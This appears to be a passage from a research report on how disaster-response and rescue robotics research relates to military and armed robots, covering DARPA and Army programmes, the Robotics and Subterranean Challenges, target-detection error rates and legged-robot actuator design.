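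The Dallas killing was the first time American police had killed someone with a robot, but soldiers had already done so in Iraq in the mid-2000s, when they taped a Claymore mine to a small surveillance robot, sent it down an alley and killed a man. Neither robot came from iRobot. The Dallas killing shows how little a police force needs to turn a bomb-disposal robot into a weapon, but it is not evidence that rescue research led to weapons, because the Andros did not come from DARPA's programme.

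San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots armed with explosives in extreme situations, then withdrew the permission a week later.

### Why a new payload is enough

A teleoperated robot carries a load to a place its operator can't safely reach, sends back video and responds to commands. Many bomb-disposal robots also carry a disruptor, which fires into a bomb to break it apart, so their operators already fire a device by remote control. To arm the robot, an engineer replaces the tool with a gun and adds a mount that can aim it and absorb the recoil, along with commands to arm and fire. The robot doesn't need software that recognises an enemy, because the operator does that on the screen.

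The same flexibility makes these robots useful for rescue. In *PackBot*, Yamauchi describes how iRobot's engineers built a chemical and radiation sensor in six weeks, plugged it into the robot's standard payload connector and sent four of the robots to Iraq. Another payload was a stretcher for recovering the wounded, and connectors like this can often take weapons too.

Arming the robot was much easier than making it safe. An eight-second delay that merely wastes time on a bomb-disposal robot could kill friendly soldiers near a robot with a machine gun. The first demonstrators therefore took about a month to build, but SWORDS took roughly four years to reach an infantry unit, which then couldn't move it. The Dallas police avoided the problem because an explosive charge needs no aiming and their robot had to work only once. The Army's safety tests slowed a weapons programme, but they could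 not have stopped police officers from improvising with a robot they already owned.

### Robots that nobody armed

Armed robots were rare. In August 2007, when three armed SWORDS robots were in Iraq, American forces had more than 5,000 ground robots there and in Afghanistan, "all but a handful of them unarmed", according to StrategyPage. Most of them kept people away from bombs, as their operators had wanted.

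The number of lives that bomb-disposal robots saved is uncertain. Ellen Purdy, who ran the Pentagon's joint ground robotics office, told Defense One that they had saved thousands. A defence official who received the Navy's blast-damaged robots counted more than 260 between 1997 and 2012 and estimated that each had prevented at least one casualty. That estimate assumes a person would otherwise have been standing next to every bomb, and both officials had reason to value the programme. But technicians did have to walk up to bombs that robots could not reach, so the robots probably saved many lives, though nobody can give an exact number.

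Civilian rescuers gained less at first. Murphy wrote in 2004 that no manufacturer made a robot specifically for urban search and rescue, and that no federal search team owned one. Buyers faced long waits for the models that had worked at the World Trade Center, partly because the military wanted them too. PackBots later entered the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant, where radiation kept engineers out.

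There is only limited evidence for the charge that DARPA's rescue research produced armed robots. The PackBot clearly came from the programme, but its armed versions did not reach combat in this period. An armed TALON did reach a war zone, but TALON's connection to the programme is less clear. Murphy writes that most of the robots at the World Trade Center were either products of the programme or machines its contractors were using, but does not specify which description fits TALON. On the evidence scale used here, the link from DARPA's rescue research to SWORDS is moderate at best.

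## Human-robot teaming research, 2001–2026

The robots that searched the rubble of the World Trade Center and the bomb-disposal robots used in Iraq all needed a person to steer them. Remote control protects the operator but ties up at least one soldier for each machine. In 2001 the Army Research Laboratory (ARL) began to fund alliances of companies and universities to develop robots that find their own way and take orders, so that one soldier can direct several. Researchers call this field human-robot teaming. Fire brigades could also use its results, but the Army funded it for soldiers, and by 2026 software that grew out of it was steering vehicles in weapons tests.

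### The Army's university alliances

In an ARL alliance, a lead company or university, its partners and the laboratory's scientists follow a shared research plan for up to ten years. One early alliance developed a laser radar, which measures distance with pulses of light. Seffers reports in *Robots Hunt for New Role as Man's Best Friend on Battlefield* that the sensor went to the Mobile Detection Assessment and Response System, a robot that guards military depots.

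The Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, led by General Dynamics Robotic Systems, followed in 2010 with $63.2 million for its first five years. Its ultimate goal, according to ARL's *Army leverages private industry, academia to advance robotics research* (2010), was robots that could work "for and alongside Soldiers". The alliance's *FY 2011 Annual Program Plan* (2011) lists Carnegie Mellon, Pennsylvania, Central Florida and Florida A&M as its university members. Other members were Boston Dynamics, NASA's JPL and QinetiQ North America, whose group made the armed MAARS robot.

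The Army planned from the start to use the results elsewhere. Army Guide's *General Dynamics Robotic Systems-Led Team Awarded Collaborative Technology Alliance Agreement* describes a second five-year option worth $67 million and a parallel contract for moving the technology into other government programmes. The parallel contract was worth up to $90 million, more than the budget for the first five years of research. The intended vehicles ranged from robots a soldier could carry to "ground combat vehicles", according to the U.S. Army's *Army's robotics alliance rallies researchers to develop robots for future combat*. A 2017 Army briefing that covered the alliance quoted a strategic plan whose ultimate objective included the "lethality of the Soldier and small unit".

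The demonstrations looked much less warlike. AFCEA's *Perception, Manipulation and Teaming Generate Army Robotics Achievements* reports that at the closing event in Pittsburgh in 2019, robots cleared debris from roads, moved containers after identifying their contents and crossed rough ground. Boston Dynamics, which supplied the alliance's expertise in walking robots, had left after Google bought it.

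ARL ran two other long alliances with universities. The Micro Autonomous Systems and Technology alliance began in 2008 under the arms company BAE Systems, with $38 million for five years. Its partners included the universities of Michigan, Maryland and Pennsylvania, and it worked on robots small enough to hold in one hand, which soldiers could send into a building ahead of them. The Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems and Technology alliance began in 2017 with $27 million for five years. The University of Pennsylvania (Penn) led it, with MIT and Georgia Tech as main partners, and it studied mixed swarms of air and ground robots that keep working when some fail. Penn listed hostage rescue, gathering information after natural disasters and humanitarian missions among the uses.

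Penn's robotics centre, the GRASP Lab, still presents humanitarian and military uses together. When a NATO delegation visited in June 2026, faculty and students presented work on search and rescue, swarm intelligence and decision-making with AI (GRASP Lab, 2026). The Italian general who led the delegation called the lab's advances "operationally decisive".

### DARPA's fast drones and swarms

DARPA's Fast Lightweight Autonomy programme, which began in 2015, aimed to make a small drone fly through cluttered buildings at up to 20 metres per second without a pilot, GPS or an outside computer. Penn had one team, and MIT shared another with Draper, a laboratory it had owned until 1973. In the 2018 tests at a disaster-training site in Georgia, the drones flew down alleys and in through a window, searched rooms while mapping them, and left by the stairs and an open door.

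DARPA suggested using such a drone to scout a hostile town before a mission or to search earthquake-damaged buildings for survivors. It planned to hand the algorithms to the Army Research Laboratory (ARL) for further military development, but that doesn't establish that any weapon uses them.

The name of the other programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), makes its military purpose clear. DARPA wanted small infantry units to direct 250 or more air and ground robots in a city. In the second field test, at Fort Benning in June 2019, the robots had to surround and isolate a building, a task DARPA compared to firefighters cordoning off a fire. The next round of contracts focused on how people and swarms work together, according to Defense Daily's *DARPA Conducts Second Experimental Autonomous ‘Swarming’ Test*. In the last test, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one person directed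 130 real robots and 30 simulated ones. Timothy Chung managed both OFFSET and DARPA's competition for robots that search underground.

### What a rescue robot and a scout share

These projects all needed software for the same few tasks, and most of that software works equally well in a collapsed school and a defended village.

A robot in an unknown building must first map it while locating itself on the map. It measures the distance to the walls, moves, measures again and matches the two sets of measurements to work out how far it has travelled. Small errors add up until the robot recognises a place it has already visited and corrects the whole route. The map also needs labels, such as "door" or "stairs", before the robot can follow instructions about them. Stuart Young, the ARL manager of the robotics alliance, considered this labelling the alliance's main advance. In the U.S. Army's *Army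 advances robotics research*, he said that older robots had treated the world as a set of measurements, while the new ones worked with concepts as people do. His description of the new robots is generous, since labelling a shape correctly requires far less than human understanding.

Once it has a map, the robot plans a route by giving each stretch a penalty and choosing the route with the lowest total. A rescue team might give a high penalty to a weak floor. Engineers at Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that does defence research, worked with ARL on a planner that also counted the risk of being seen, and a team of robots reached its objective undetected.

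Task allocation means deciding which robot does what. Suppose robot A is 2 minutes from a stairwell and 5 from a basement, while robot B is 3 minutes from the stairwell and 9 from the basement. If each job in turn goes to the nearest free robot, A goes to the stairwell, B goes to the basement, and the team needs 9 minutes to reach both. If A takes the basement and B the stairwell, it needs 5. Planners compare such combinations for dozens of robots, and the arithmetic is the same whether the robots are sent to search or to attack.

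Spoken commands save the operator from steering the robot. The software matches each phrase to an object on the labelled map, and if two objects fit equally well, the robot asks which one the operator means. In Army Technology's example, a soldier sends a robot to "the building", and the robot asks whether that means the one on the left or the one on the right. ARL's later work also let robots report what they had seen, including battle damage, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy*.

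The last subject is trust. The aim is for people to rely on a robot as much as its record justifies. Commanders in Iraq lost confidence in the armed SWORDS robot after its turret reportedly moved without a command. People in danger, however, may trust a machine too much. In a Georgia Tech experiment published in 2016 and partly funded by the Air Force, a robot guided volunteers through a building, and researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants in the main test followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it lose its way. This matters for designing evacuation robots and for asking soldiers to check a machine's choice of target.

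### One detector, two jobs

Object detection is the clearest example of what carries over from rescue to combat and what doesn't. Suppose a drone's detector examines 1,000 objects in a ruined town, 10 of which are people. If it detects 95% of the people and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, it will flag on average 9.5 people and 19.8 other objects, such as coats and warm pipes. Only about one in three flags will mark a person.

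This detector would help a rescue team by giving it 29 places to check instead of 1,000. The team would lose some time on about 20 wasted visits. An armed drone that fired at every flag would aim two of every three shots at something that was not a person. The detector also cannot tell a fighter from a civilian. If two of the ten people were enemy fighters, about 6% of the flags would mark a fighter.

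An engineer can change these numbers without rewriting the software. A detector gives every object a score and flags those above a threshold, so with a higher threshold it raises fewer false alarms but misses more people. The second row of the table shows plausible figures for a stricter setting.

| Setting | People flagged, of 10 | Other objects flagged, of 990 | Share of flags that mark a person |
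|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 70% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 7 | 1 | 88% |

The strict setting is less bad for a weapon, but it would leave three of the ten people in the rubble.

Test results can also mislead when the mix of objects changes. If the developers had tested the first setting on 1,000 pictures, half of them of people, it would have flagged 475 people and 10 other objects, so 98% of its flags would have been right. In the ruined town, the figure falls to 32% with the same software. A test for rescue work mainly has to measure how many people the detector misses, while a test for a weapon has to measure how often it flags the wrong thing in places where targets are rare and people may be hiding or trying to surrender. Developers can therefore move the software from one job to the other in an afternoon, but they have to collect new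 evidence that it is safe.

### What the funding calls asked for

When universities take on such work, they see a funding call and rarely a finished weapon. Widder and colleagues started with 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website and kept the 9,292 that came from the Pentagon. Limiting these to PDFs left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They built a searchable database, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to follow programmes from year to year, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. The software helped them choose what to read closely. Their findings are interpretations of selected calls and don't measure how common each pattern is.

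Some military funding calls blurred the line between basic and applied research. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which funds individual professors, invited "blue sky" research with no product in mind. But it also asked for revolutionary capabilities for the Pentagon and for students trained to join the defence workforce. Another call offered basic research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things", with a route to applied funding later. A professor with either grant could truthfully describe the work as basic research.

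The second pattern is what they call "one small problem". Funders praise a method in a call, name something that keeps it from working in realistic conditions and offer money to fix it. In a 2011 call on game theory, they complained that the theory described "emotionless geniuses" rather than ordinary people. In a 2021 call, they praised reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, but doubted that it would help with practical problems. Funders had been harsher on deep learning, the use of large neural networks, in calls from 2017 and 2018, where they wrote of its "crippling fragility" and sometimes barred it. Within a few years, they treated its spread as inevitable while still listing its flaws.

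Almost any call for research, including one on cancer, describes progress and then a gap, so the pattern alone proves little. How the call defines the gap matters more. In 2010 DARPA, through its Mind's Eye programme, sought a camera for ground robots that could recognise actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and predict the next one. One illustration showed a boy carrying a box towards a soldier, probably to hand it over. Widder and colleagues point out that in some wars a soldier might shoot the boy for approaching. A similar camera could help a rescue team, but DARPA specified surveillance, and the specified use determines which scenes researchers collect and which mistakes they try to remove.

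Widder and colleagues also argue that the term "human-machine teaming" helps to legitimise further automation of weapons. They give two reasons. A robot needs considerable autonomy before it can be a teammate, so calls for better teams are also calls for more autonomy. The word "team" also reassures the public that a person remains in charge. Their evidence supports the first point well, but the second is harder to show from funding calls, which are written for researchers, not the public.

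The study's main limit, which it acknowledges, is that it covers calls and not contracts. Calls show what an agency hoped for, but not who won the money, what they built or whether anyone used it. Influence also ran from universities to the Pentagon, as techniques such as generative adversarial networks, which produce artificial images, appeared in Pentagon calls soon after they became fashionable among academics. This doesn't perfectly fit either side of the older dispute over Cold War physics, since the sponsor was borrowing ideas from scientists as well as steering them.

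### From the laboratory to Fort Knox

On 15 October 2026, four uncrewed vehicles searched for targets on a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. US European Command wanted to know whether they could go ahead of troops and find the enemy. An operator received satellite images of a simulated threat and sent the vehicles to investigate. One climbed a hill while the other three waited. It detected a possible target and stopped by itself. It carried a drone that could inspect a target or deliver a munition, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026). Two more vehicles moved up in support, and after a human gave the command to fire, a simulated rocket struck a target about 300 yards away.

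Campbell and Slayton report in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (2026) that the vehicles came from DARPA's Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency programme (RACER). RACER began in 2021 and produced software that could steer any suitably equipped vehicle across country without GPS or a prepared map. DARPA tested it on vehicles based on the Polaris RAZR, a light off-road buggy, and on 12-ton tracked machines, described in *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024). The software predicts the ground it can't yet see, much as a driver expects the road to continue beyond the top of a hill, and slows the vehicle when the prediction is doubtful.

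The payloads changed quickly. In October 2025 Army engineers paired a tracked RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. The payload is explosive, but this use is not lethal because the target is the mines. A month later, soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise sent the smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. DARPA announced in *RACER's finish line* (2026) that the programme was nearing its end, so the Fort Knox test reused the programme's vehicles after its planned experiments were over. The rocket at Fort Knox was simulated, but the vehicles rehearsed finding targets for a weapon.

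RACER drew heavily on earlier university research. In 2018 ARL scientists met Byron Boots, a machine-learning researcher, at a conference where he was showing work on small radio-controlled cars. They invited him to apply that work to military vehicles and gave his students data from difficult terrain. Boots later led a University of Washington team in RACER. In 2023 he said the team had built on ARL-funded basic research in perception, planning and control, a remark ARL reprints in *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026). RACER's manager, Stuart Young, had run ARL's robotics alliance.

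On this report's evidence scale, the link from RACER to the Fort Knox test is strong because both used the same vehicles. The link from ARL-funded research at the University of Washington to RACER is also strong because both the university and ARL describe it, but the university was not a member of the robotics alliance. The evidence linking the alliance itself to RACER is moderate. The two shared a manager and some institutions, including JPL, but there is no proof that the alliance's software carried over to RACER.

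In 2022 Boots also co-founded Overland AI, a spin-off that sells driving software and vehicles for defence. Its software has driven the Marine Corps' ROGUE Fires, an uncrewed missile launcher, in a test described by Defence Blog's *U.S. Marine Corps just tested a self-driving artillery platform*. This is lethal use as defined earlier, even though the software doesn't aim, because driving a launcher into position is part of how the weapon works. Overland AI's product director told Joint Base San Antonio that the company is also developing versions of its own vehicle, ULTRA, for evacuating casualties and countering drones.

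Other armed robots have a much weaker connection to the alliances. Mobility Engineering Technology's *US Army Tests Ground Robotics in Multinational Exercise* describes soldiers playing the enemy with Army Project Origin robots that had mounts for Javelin anti-tank missiles. Project Origin and the alliances had the same sponsor and used broadly similar techniques, but that alone is weak evidence that one contributed to the other.

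### The person who approves the shot

DARPA says its vehicles will not fire until a person tells them to, and Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes the rule that an operator "has to approve any type of engagement". This safeguard depends on how well the operator checks. If the operator reviews the 29 flags from the detector's first setting, rejects nine out of ten false alarms and approves every flag that marks a person, they will approve about 11 or 12 flags, two of them wrong. If the operator is tired or hurried and rejects only half the false alarms, ten of the approved flags will be wrong.

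In the STEADFAST project's November 2026 report on human-swarm teaming in crises, Longo argues that a human in the loop is not enough. Operators see information that software has already filtered, combined and ranked. They keep formal responsibility but may have lost the practical means to interrupt or to see the situation differently. Early design choices can then become fixed in training and standing procedure, and after an accident the blame tends to fall on the person closest to the machine.

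Longo writes mainly about disasters, where the same screens can do harm without any weapon. If responders come to rescue only people the swarm can see, they may overlook those whose needs are hard to measure. In the example above, these would be the people the stricter detector missed.

Longo treats dual use as a matter of design, because data, algorithms and categories pass between civil and military users. The remedy would be to limit a system's permitted purposes in its architecture and governance from the start. That is easier for a shared database, whose owner can refuse access, than for a detector that an engineer can copy and reset. Longo's report selectively reviews existing literature and does not test these ideas on operators. DARPA planned further trials with soldiers for December 2026, and mentioned carrying supplies and evacuating casualties as other possible uses of the vehicles.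 Such trials could measure how often a soldier under pressure rejects a wrong target, a rate that was assumed in the calculation above.

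## Disaster-response competitions, 2012–2021

While the Army was paying universities for robots that work beside soldiers, DARPA ran two public contests for disaster-response robots. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge (2012–2015), robots had to drive, climb and use tools as a worker in a damaged power plant would. In the Subterranean Challenge (2018–2021), they had to search tunnels and caves. Critics warned that the first contest would lead to robot soldiers, a warning that can be partly tested against what some of the teams did later.

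### From Fukushima to the 2015 finals

On 12 March 2011, the day after an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, workers entered the dark reactor buildings to vent hydrogen by hand. They reached their radiation limits and had to turn back, and over the following days hydrogen explosions wrecked much of the site. American companies sent robots, including the PackBot and TALON, but plant staff needed weeks to learn to operate them. By then the robots could do little more than survey the damage and measure radiation. Pratt, the DARPA manager who ran the contest that followed, wrote in *Robot to the rescue* (2013) that the contest's goal was to let people intervene in a disaster without the danger holding them back.

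DARPA consulted rescue workers and chose eight tasks for the first physical round, the Trials of December 2013. A robot had to drive a utility vehicle, cross rough ground, clear debris from a doorway, open doors, climb a ladder, cut through a wall, close valves and connect a fire hose. Some teams built their own robots. Others wrote software for Atlas, a humanoid robot that Boston Dynamics had developed with DARPA money. These teams received an Atlas for doing well in a simulated round.

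The US Department of Commerce classed Atlas as a munition, and MIT, like most universities, does not allow munitions on campus. According to *Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios* in Communications of the ACM, the MIT team could not accept delivery until August 2013, after persuading officials to reclassify the robot as a "sensitive device". That left the team four months to prepare.

The finals took place in Pomona, California, in June 2015. DARPA dropped the ladder and fire hose tasks and added stairs, getting out of the vehicle and a surprise task. The table draws on the Trials scores in Pratt (2014), *DARPA Robotics Challenge From Trials to Finals*, and the comparison in Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*.

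| | Trials, December 2013 | Finals, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams competing | 16 | 23 |
| Time allowed | 30 minutes per task | One hour for all eight tasks |
| Power cables and safety lines | Yes | No |
| Top score | 27 of 32 (SCHAFT, Japan) | 8 of 8 (three teams) |
| Teams with more than half the points | 3 | 10 |
| Teams with no points | 3 | 4 |

KAIST, a South Korean university, won $2 million as the fastest of the three teams with full marks, finishing in about 44 minutes. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) won $1 million, and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue won $500,000. *Korean Robot Makers Walk Off With $2 Million Prize* (Markoff, 2015) reports that on the first day no team completed the course until seven and a half hours after the start.

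### Operators and falls

Pratt called the robots "mostly puppets with a little bit of smarts in them" (quoted in Thielman, 2015, *Man behind Darpa's robotics challenge*). The most detailed account of how operators and robots divided the work is *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who competed themselves and collected reports from other teams. They found that no robot was either fully teleoperated or fully autonomous. Typically an operator marked a valve in the camera image, and the robot's software worked out its exact position and size, planned the steps and the arm movement, and kept the robot balanced. Most teams had written only one plan for each task. No robot could have followed an instruction such as "turn valve 204" by itself.

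DARPA degraded the radio link to reward robots that could do short tasks on their own, but a slow channel stayed open throughout, and teams relied on it. At the earlier Trials, where the link was better, SCHAFT had won largely because a very skilled operator controlled its robot live.

The 23 robots in the finals fell dozens of times over the two days, according to *DARPA challenge robots slowly move toward better disaster recovery* (Neely, 2015). Atkeson and colleagues blame people more than machines, noting that each of the top six teams made a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Small surprises also mattered. KAIST, for example, had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. No two-legged robot that fell got up again, though Tartan Rescue's tracked robot, CHIMP, did.

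Atkeson and colleagues judged that only two of the teams that attempted every task, one of them their own, would have been useful in a disaster too dangerous for people to go in and help the robot. They thought none could have coped with Fukushima.

### SCHAFT

The team that won the 2013 Trials existed because the University of Tokyo banned military research. Junichi Urata and Yuto Nakanishi, assistant professors at the university, had worked on humanoid robots there for about a decade. In 2010 they reported a compact liquid-cooled motor that was fast and strong without overheating. They fitted such motors to a pair of robot legs, and Urata demonstrated the robot's balance by kicking it repeatedly.

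DARPA wanted foreign teams in its contest, and Nakanishi and Urata wanted to enter, but the university barred them from accepting money from a military agency. They resigned in 2012 and founded SCHAFT, with Nakanishi as chief executive and Urata as chief technology officer. DARPA chose the company as one of seven hardware teams, each of which received about $1.8 million in the first phase. IEEE Spectrum reports that SCHAFT struggled to raise money from Japanese investors before a start-up incubator and an investment firm backed it.

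Google approached SCHAFT in mid-2013 and bought it that November, a month before the Trials. SCHAFT's engineers had built replicas of every task and practised on them, and they scored seven points more than any other team. They refused to speak to reporters and tried to keep photographers away from the robot.

After Google bought SCHAFT, press reports in early 2014 suggested that Google wanted no financial ties to the US military, though Google did not comment. SCHAFT then gave up its DARPA funding and moved to the contest's self-funded track. According to Live Science's *Google-Owned Company Rejects Military Funds for Robotics Contest*, this allowed DARPA to invite three more teams, which had tied on eight points. One of them was KAIST, which went on to win the contest. Google later withdrew SCHAFT from the contest, and in 2018 Google's parent company, Alphabet, shut SCHAFT down.

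Markoff reports that the Japanese government responded to the withdrawal by funding Japanese teams with money from the education ministry. Five of these teams entered the finals, and the University of Tokyo was among the competitors. The university could therefore take part in a Pentagon-run contest as long as somebody else paid, even though two of its researchers had been required to resign to enter the same contest with DARPA's money.

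Neither refusal kept the technology away from DARPA. Tokyo's ban kept military money out of the laboratory, but the founders took their knowledge of motors and walking with them when they left. Google withdrew SCHAFT from the contest, but Markoff reports that its technology contributed to a redesign of the seven Atlas robots that other teams used in the finals. The technology went to a military-funded rescue contest, not a weapon, but its transfer shows that funding rules do little to control where knowledge goes once people can change employers.

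### The argument over rifles

Mark Gubrud, a former nanophysicist who first proposed a ban on autonomous weapons in 1988, went to the 2013 Trials to warn people about such weapons. The Verge's *Should a robot decide when to kill?* (2014) quotes him saying that DARPA was "trying to put a face on it" by talking about disasters. He argued that the agency's real interest was in robots that could replace soldiers in urban combat.

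In KPBS's *When Robots Can Kill, It's Unclear Who Will Be To Blame*, Illah Nourbakhsh, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist who had avoided military funding, objected that a robot that can drive an ordinary car, climb a ladder and operate a jackhammer "can manipulate an AK-47". He added that it could also work the controls of conventional military machines.

DARPA answered that the contest was for disaster response and would not produce lethal or fully autonomous systems. Pratt conceded that some of the technology might eventually end up in such systems, but said the same was true of robots that help factory workers or the elderly. He said DARPA had tried to be honest about this with teams that were uneasy about defence money. DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, said the agency made such investments because it expected them to matter for national security. Doug Stephen, an engineer on the IHMC team,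 accepted that the same abilities could transfer to the battlefield and said "absolutely anything" could be weaponized.

Both sides therefore agreed that the technology could be used in weapons. They disagreed about DARPA's motive and about how likely that use was.

The documents on motive partly support both sides, since they show a military interest in the technology but no plan for a weapon. Pratt's 2014 slides give several reasons for choosing disasters: disaster relief is one of the Pentagon's ten primary missions, everyone appreciates it, and it would attract the "best and brightest" from anywhere in the world. The last two reasons are about public approval and recruitment, which is close to what Gubrud suspected. In 2015 Pratt also told the Guardian that robots could cut the high cost of supplying soldiers abroad. But supplying soldiers does not involve shooting, and no task in the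 contest required a robot to recognise a target, carry a weapon or absorb recoil.

Nourbakhsh was right in principle, but his example is an unlikely, roundabout way to build an armed robot. Army technicians armed a TALON in about a month by bolting weapons to it, without having to teach it to hold a rifle. A humanoid that falls over while turning a valve would be a worse gun platform than a tracked robot from 2003. Hands and legs would matter more for the other half of Nourbakhsh's warning, because an army could use such robots to drive vehicles it already owned.

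### The Subterranean Challenge

DARPA was more open about the military purpose of its next contest, the Subterranean Challenge. Its manager, Timothy Chung, who also ran the agency's offensive swarm programme, wanted better ways to map and search underground spaces "during time-sensitive combat operations or disaster response scenarios" (quoted in DARPA, 2021). The contest cost $82 million and attracted 20 teams, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari et al., 2022). Teams competed in mine-like tunnels in August 2019 and in a multi-storey urban structure in February 2020. DARPA cancelled the physical cave event planned for August 2020 and combined all three settings in the final in September 2021. A parallel contest tested software in simulation.

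Each team had an hour to find 40 artefacts, which included mannequins standing in for survivors, mobile phones, backpacks, drills, ropes and rooms full of gas. A team scored a point for each artefact if it identified the type correctly and reported the position to within five metres. Only one person on each team could direct the robots.

DARPA also limited the number of reports a team could make. In the earlier rounds, according to *NeBula* (2021), a paper by the team led by NASA's JPL, each team had 25 reports for 20 artefacts, so a team could find them all only if it made no more than five mistakes. This rule favours a strict detector, which suits a weapon better than a rescue. Australia's team, from the research agency CSIRO, had its supervisor check each detection before submitting it.

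In the 2021 final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, CSIRO's team and CERBERUS, an international group led by universities, each found 23 artefacts, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break. It used drones and walking robots, and the walking robots dropped radio relays as they went. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado, came third with 18 after exploring roughly half the course. Carnegie Mellon's team found 17 and JPL's found 13. Five of the eight finalists used Spot, a four-legged robot that Boston Dynamics sells.

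Several teams included companies that already worked for the military:

- Endeavor Robotics, formerly iRobot's defence business, entered with Neya Systems and Ghost Robotics. Its president traced the company's DARPA research back to the PackBot, "our first battlefield robot", in RoboticsTomorrow's *Endeavor Robotics chosen to compete in DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2018).
- The University of Pennsylvania's team included Ghost Robotics and Exyn, which makes self-flying mapping drones (DARPA (2019) listed the partners).
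- CERBERUS included Sierra Nevada Corporation, a defence and aerospace contractor.
- MARBLE began with Scientific Systems Company, a defence software firm that also entered the simulated contest with a team of its own.

Neither Endeavor's team nor Pennsylvania's reached the final.

### Search without rescue

In the Subterranean Challenge, a team earned one point for reporting the position of a mannequin survivor, the same as for a drill. No robot had to free, treat or carry anybody. The Robotics Challenge required physical work, but none of its tasks involved a victim.

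In *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts*, Jackson and Scott (2026) see the same pattern in robotics research generally. They found the phrase "search and rescue" in 155 papers from one large robotics conference over 20 years and in about 192 from a conference on human-robot interaction. Jackson and Scott argue that such work is often entirely about search, which can also serve surveillance or killing. They call justifying harmful technology by hypothetical benefits "sidepromising".

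One of Jackson and Scott's examples is a public image set for training drones to detect people who need rescue. It contains pictures of injured and exhausted people, but also of people running or apparently hiding under cars. They admit that a rescuer might conceivably meet such scenes, though people also run and hide from drones they expect to attack them. Another example is TerminatorBot, a cylinder small enough to fire from a grenade launcher, whose inventors openly listed military reconnaissance alongside search and rescue.

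Jackson and Scott's evidence supports the general observation but does not measure it, because their counts include papers that mention rescue only in passing, and they did not classify all the papers by whether a robot helps anyone after finding them. They cite an earlier paper in which the developers of a robot that moves casualties noted the same imbalance. They also found about ten robots built specifically to pick up or transport people, several of them for wounded soldiers.

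A robot that can search but not rescue can still save lives by showing firefighters where to dig, and drones have helped in several hundred rescues worldwide. Jackson and Scott compare the number of people drones have ever helped rescue with the similar number killed by drone strikes in Pakistan in 2010 alone. The comparison has little bearing on rescue research, because the strikes came from large military aircraft that did not depend on that research.

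### Where the teams went

The best-documented transfers from the Robotics Challenge went to civilian industry. Google bought SCHAFT and Boston Dynamics, and companies developing self-driving cars hired students with skills in perception and autonomy so quickly that Atkeson and colleagues expected the rest of robotics to fall behind. IHMC continued its research for DARPA until 2016. The arms companies that took part gained little from the contest itself. Lockheed Martin's team scored 9 of 32 points at the Trials, and Raytheon's proposed humanoid never reached the Trials.

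No document connects a contest robot with a weapon in any of these cases, so the evidence for Nourbakhsh's prediction is weak so far. However, these teams are only some of the 25 that qualified for the finals, and an engineer's move to a weapons project would leave little public trace. Thielman also asked Pratt about a complaint from some people in the armed forces that Google would no longer sell them robots that public money had helped to develop. Pratt replied that DARPA did not mind, because commercial production would make the technology far cheaper and the military could later adopt specialised versions of it, as it had with mobile phones. By his reasoning, a company's refusal to sell to the Pentagon only delays the military's use of the technology.

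The Subterranean Challenge has closer ties to military work, but most of them existed before the contest. Endeavor already sold robots to the armed forces and Sierra Nevada was a defence contractor, so neither drifted into military work. JPL, which led one of the finalists, also took part in RACER, the DARPA programme whose vehicles rehearsed finding targets at Fort Knox in 2026. That link is moderate at best, because nothing shows that RACER used the tunnel software. Ghost Robotics is the clearest case of a participant whose robot later carried a weapon. Another company mounted a rifle on a Ghost Robotics walking robot in October 2021, weeks after the final.

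## Armed walking robots, 2015–2026

In October 2021, a walking robot carried a rifle. The founders of the company that made it had studied leg design at the University of Pennsylvania on an Army grant. Engineers at MIT developed a similar design, and the Chinese company Unitree later sold thousands of robots with very similar legs. American and Chinese troops have since tested weapons on walking robots.

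### Legs that feel the ground

Electric motors turn fast but with little torque (turning force), while a leg joint needs to turn slowly with a lot of torque, so engineers usually put a gearbox between them. With a gear ratio of 100, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, and the joint receives 100 times the motor's torque, minus friction losses.

The gearbox causes trouble when something pushes back. Suppose a stone knocks the leg backwards. The motor's spinning part, the rotor, has to speed up G times as fast as the leg, where G is the gear ratio, so it resists with G times as much torque. The gearbox then multiplies that resistance by G again on the way to the leg. The result is a simple relation:

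inertia felt at the leg = G² × inertia of the rotor

The table compares the same motor at three gear ratios, ignoring friction. Each robot named has roughly the ratio shown.

| Gear ratio | Torque at the leg | Motor inertia felt at the leg | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gears) | 1 | 1 | Minitaur, from Penn |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | MIT Cheetah |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | StarlETH, a Swiss research robot |

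With a gear ratio of 100, a leg that hits a kerb can't give way in time. The gear teeth bear the impact, and friction in the gearbox keeps much of the force from reaching the motor. Without gears, the force from the ground turns the motor almost directly, and the controller can detect from this movement that the foot has landed, even without a force sensor. The controller has to react quickly, because a small running robot keeps each foot on the ground for only about a tenth of a second.

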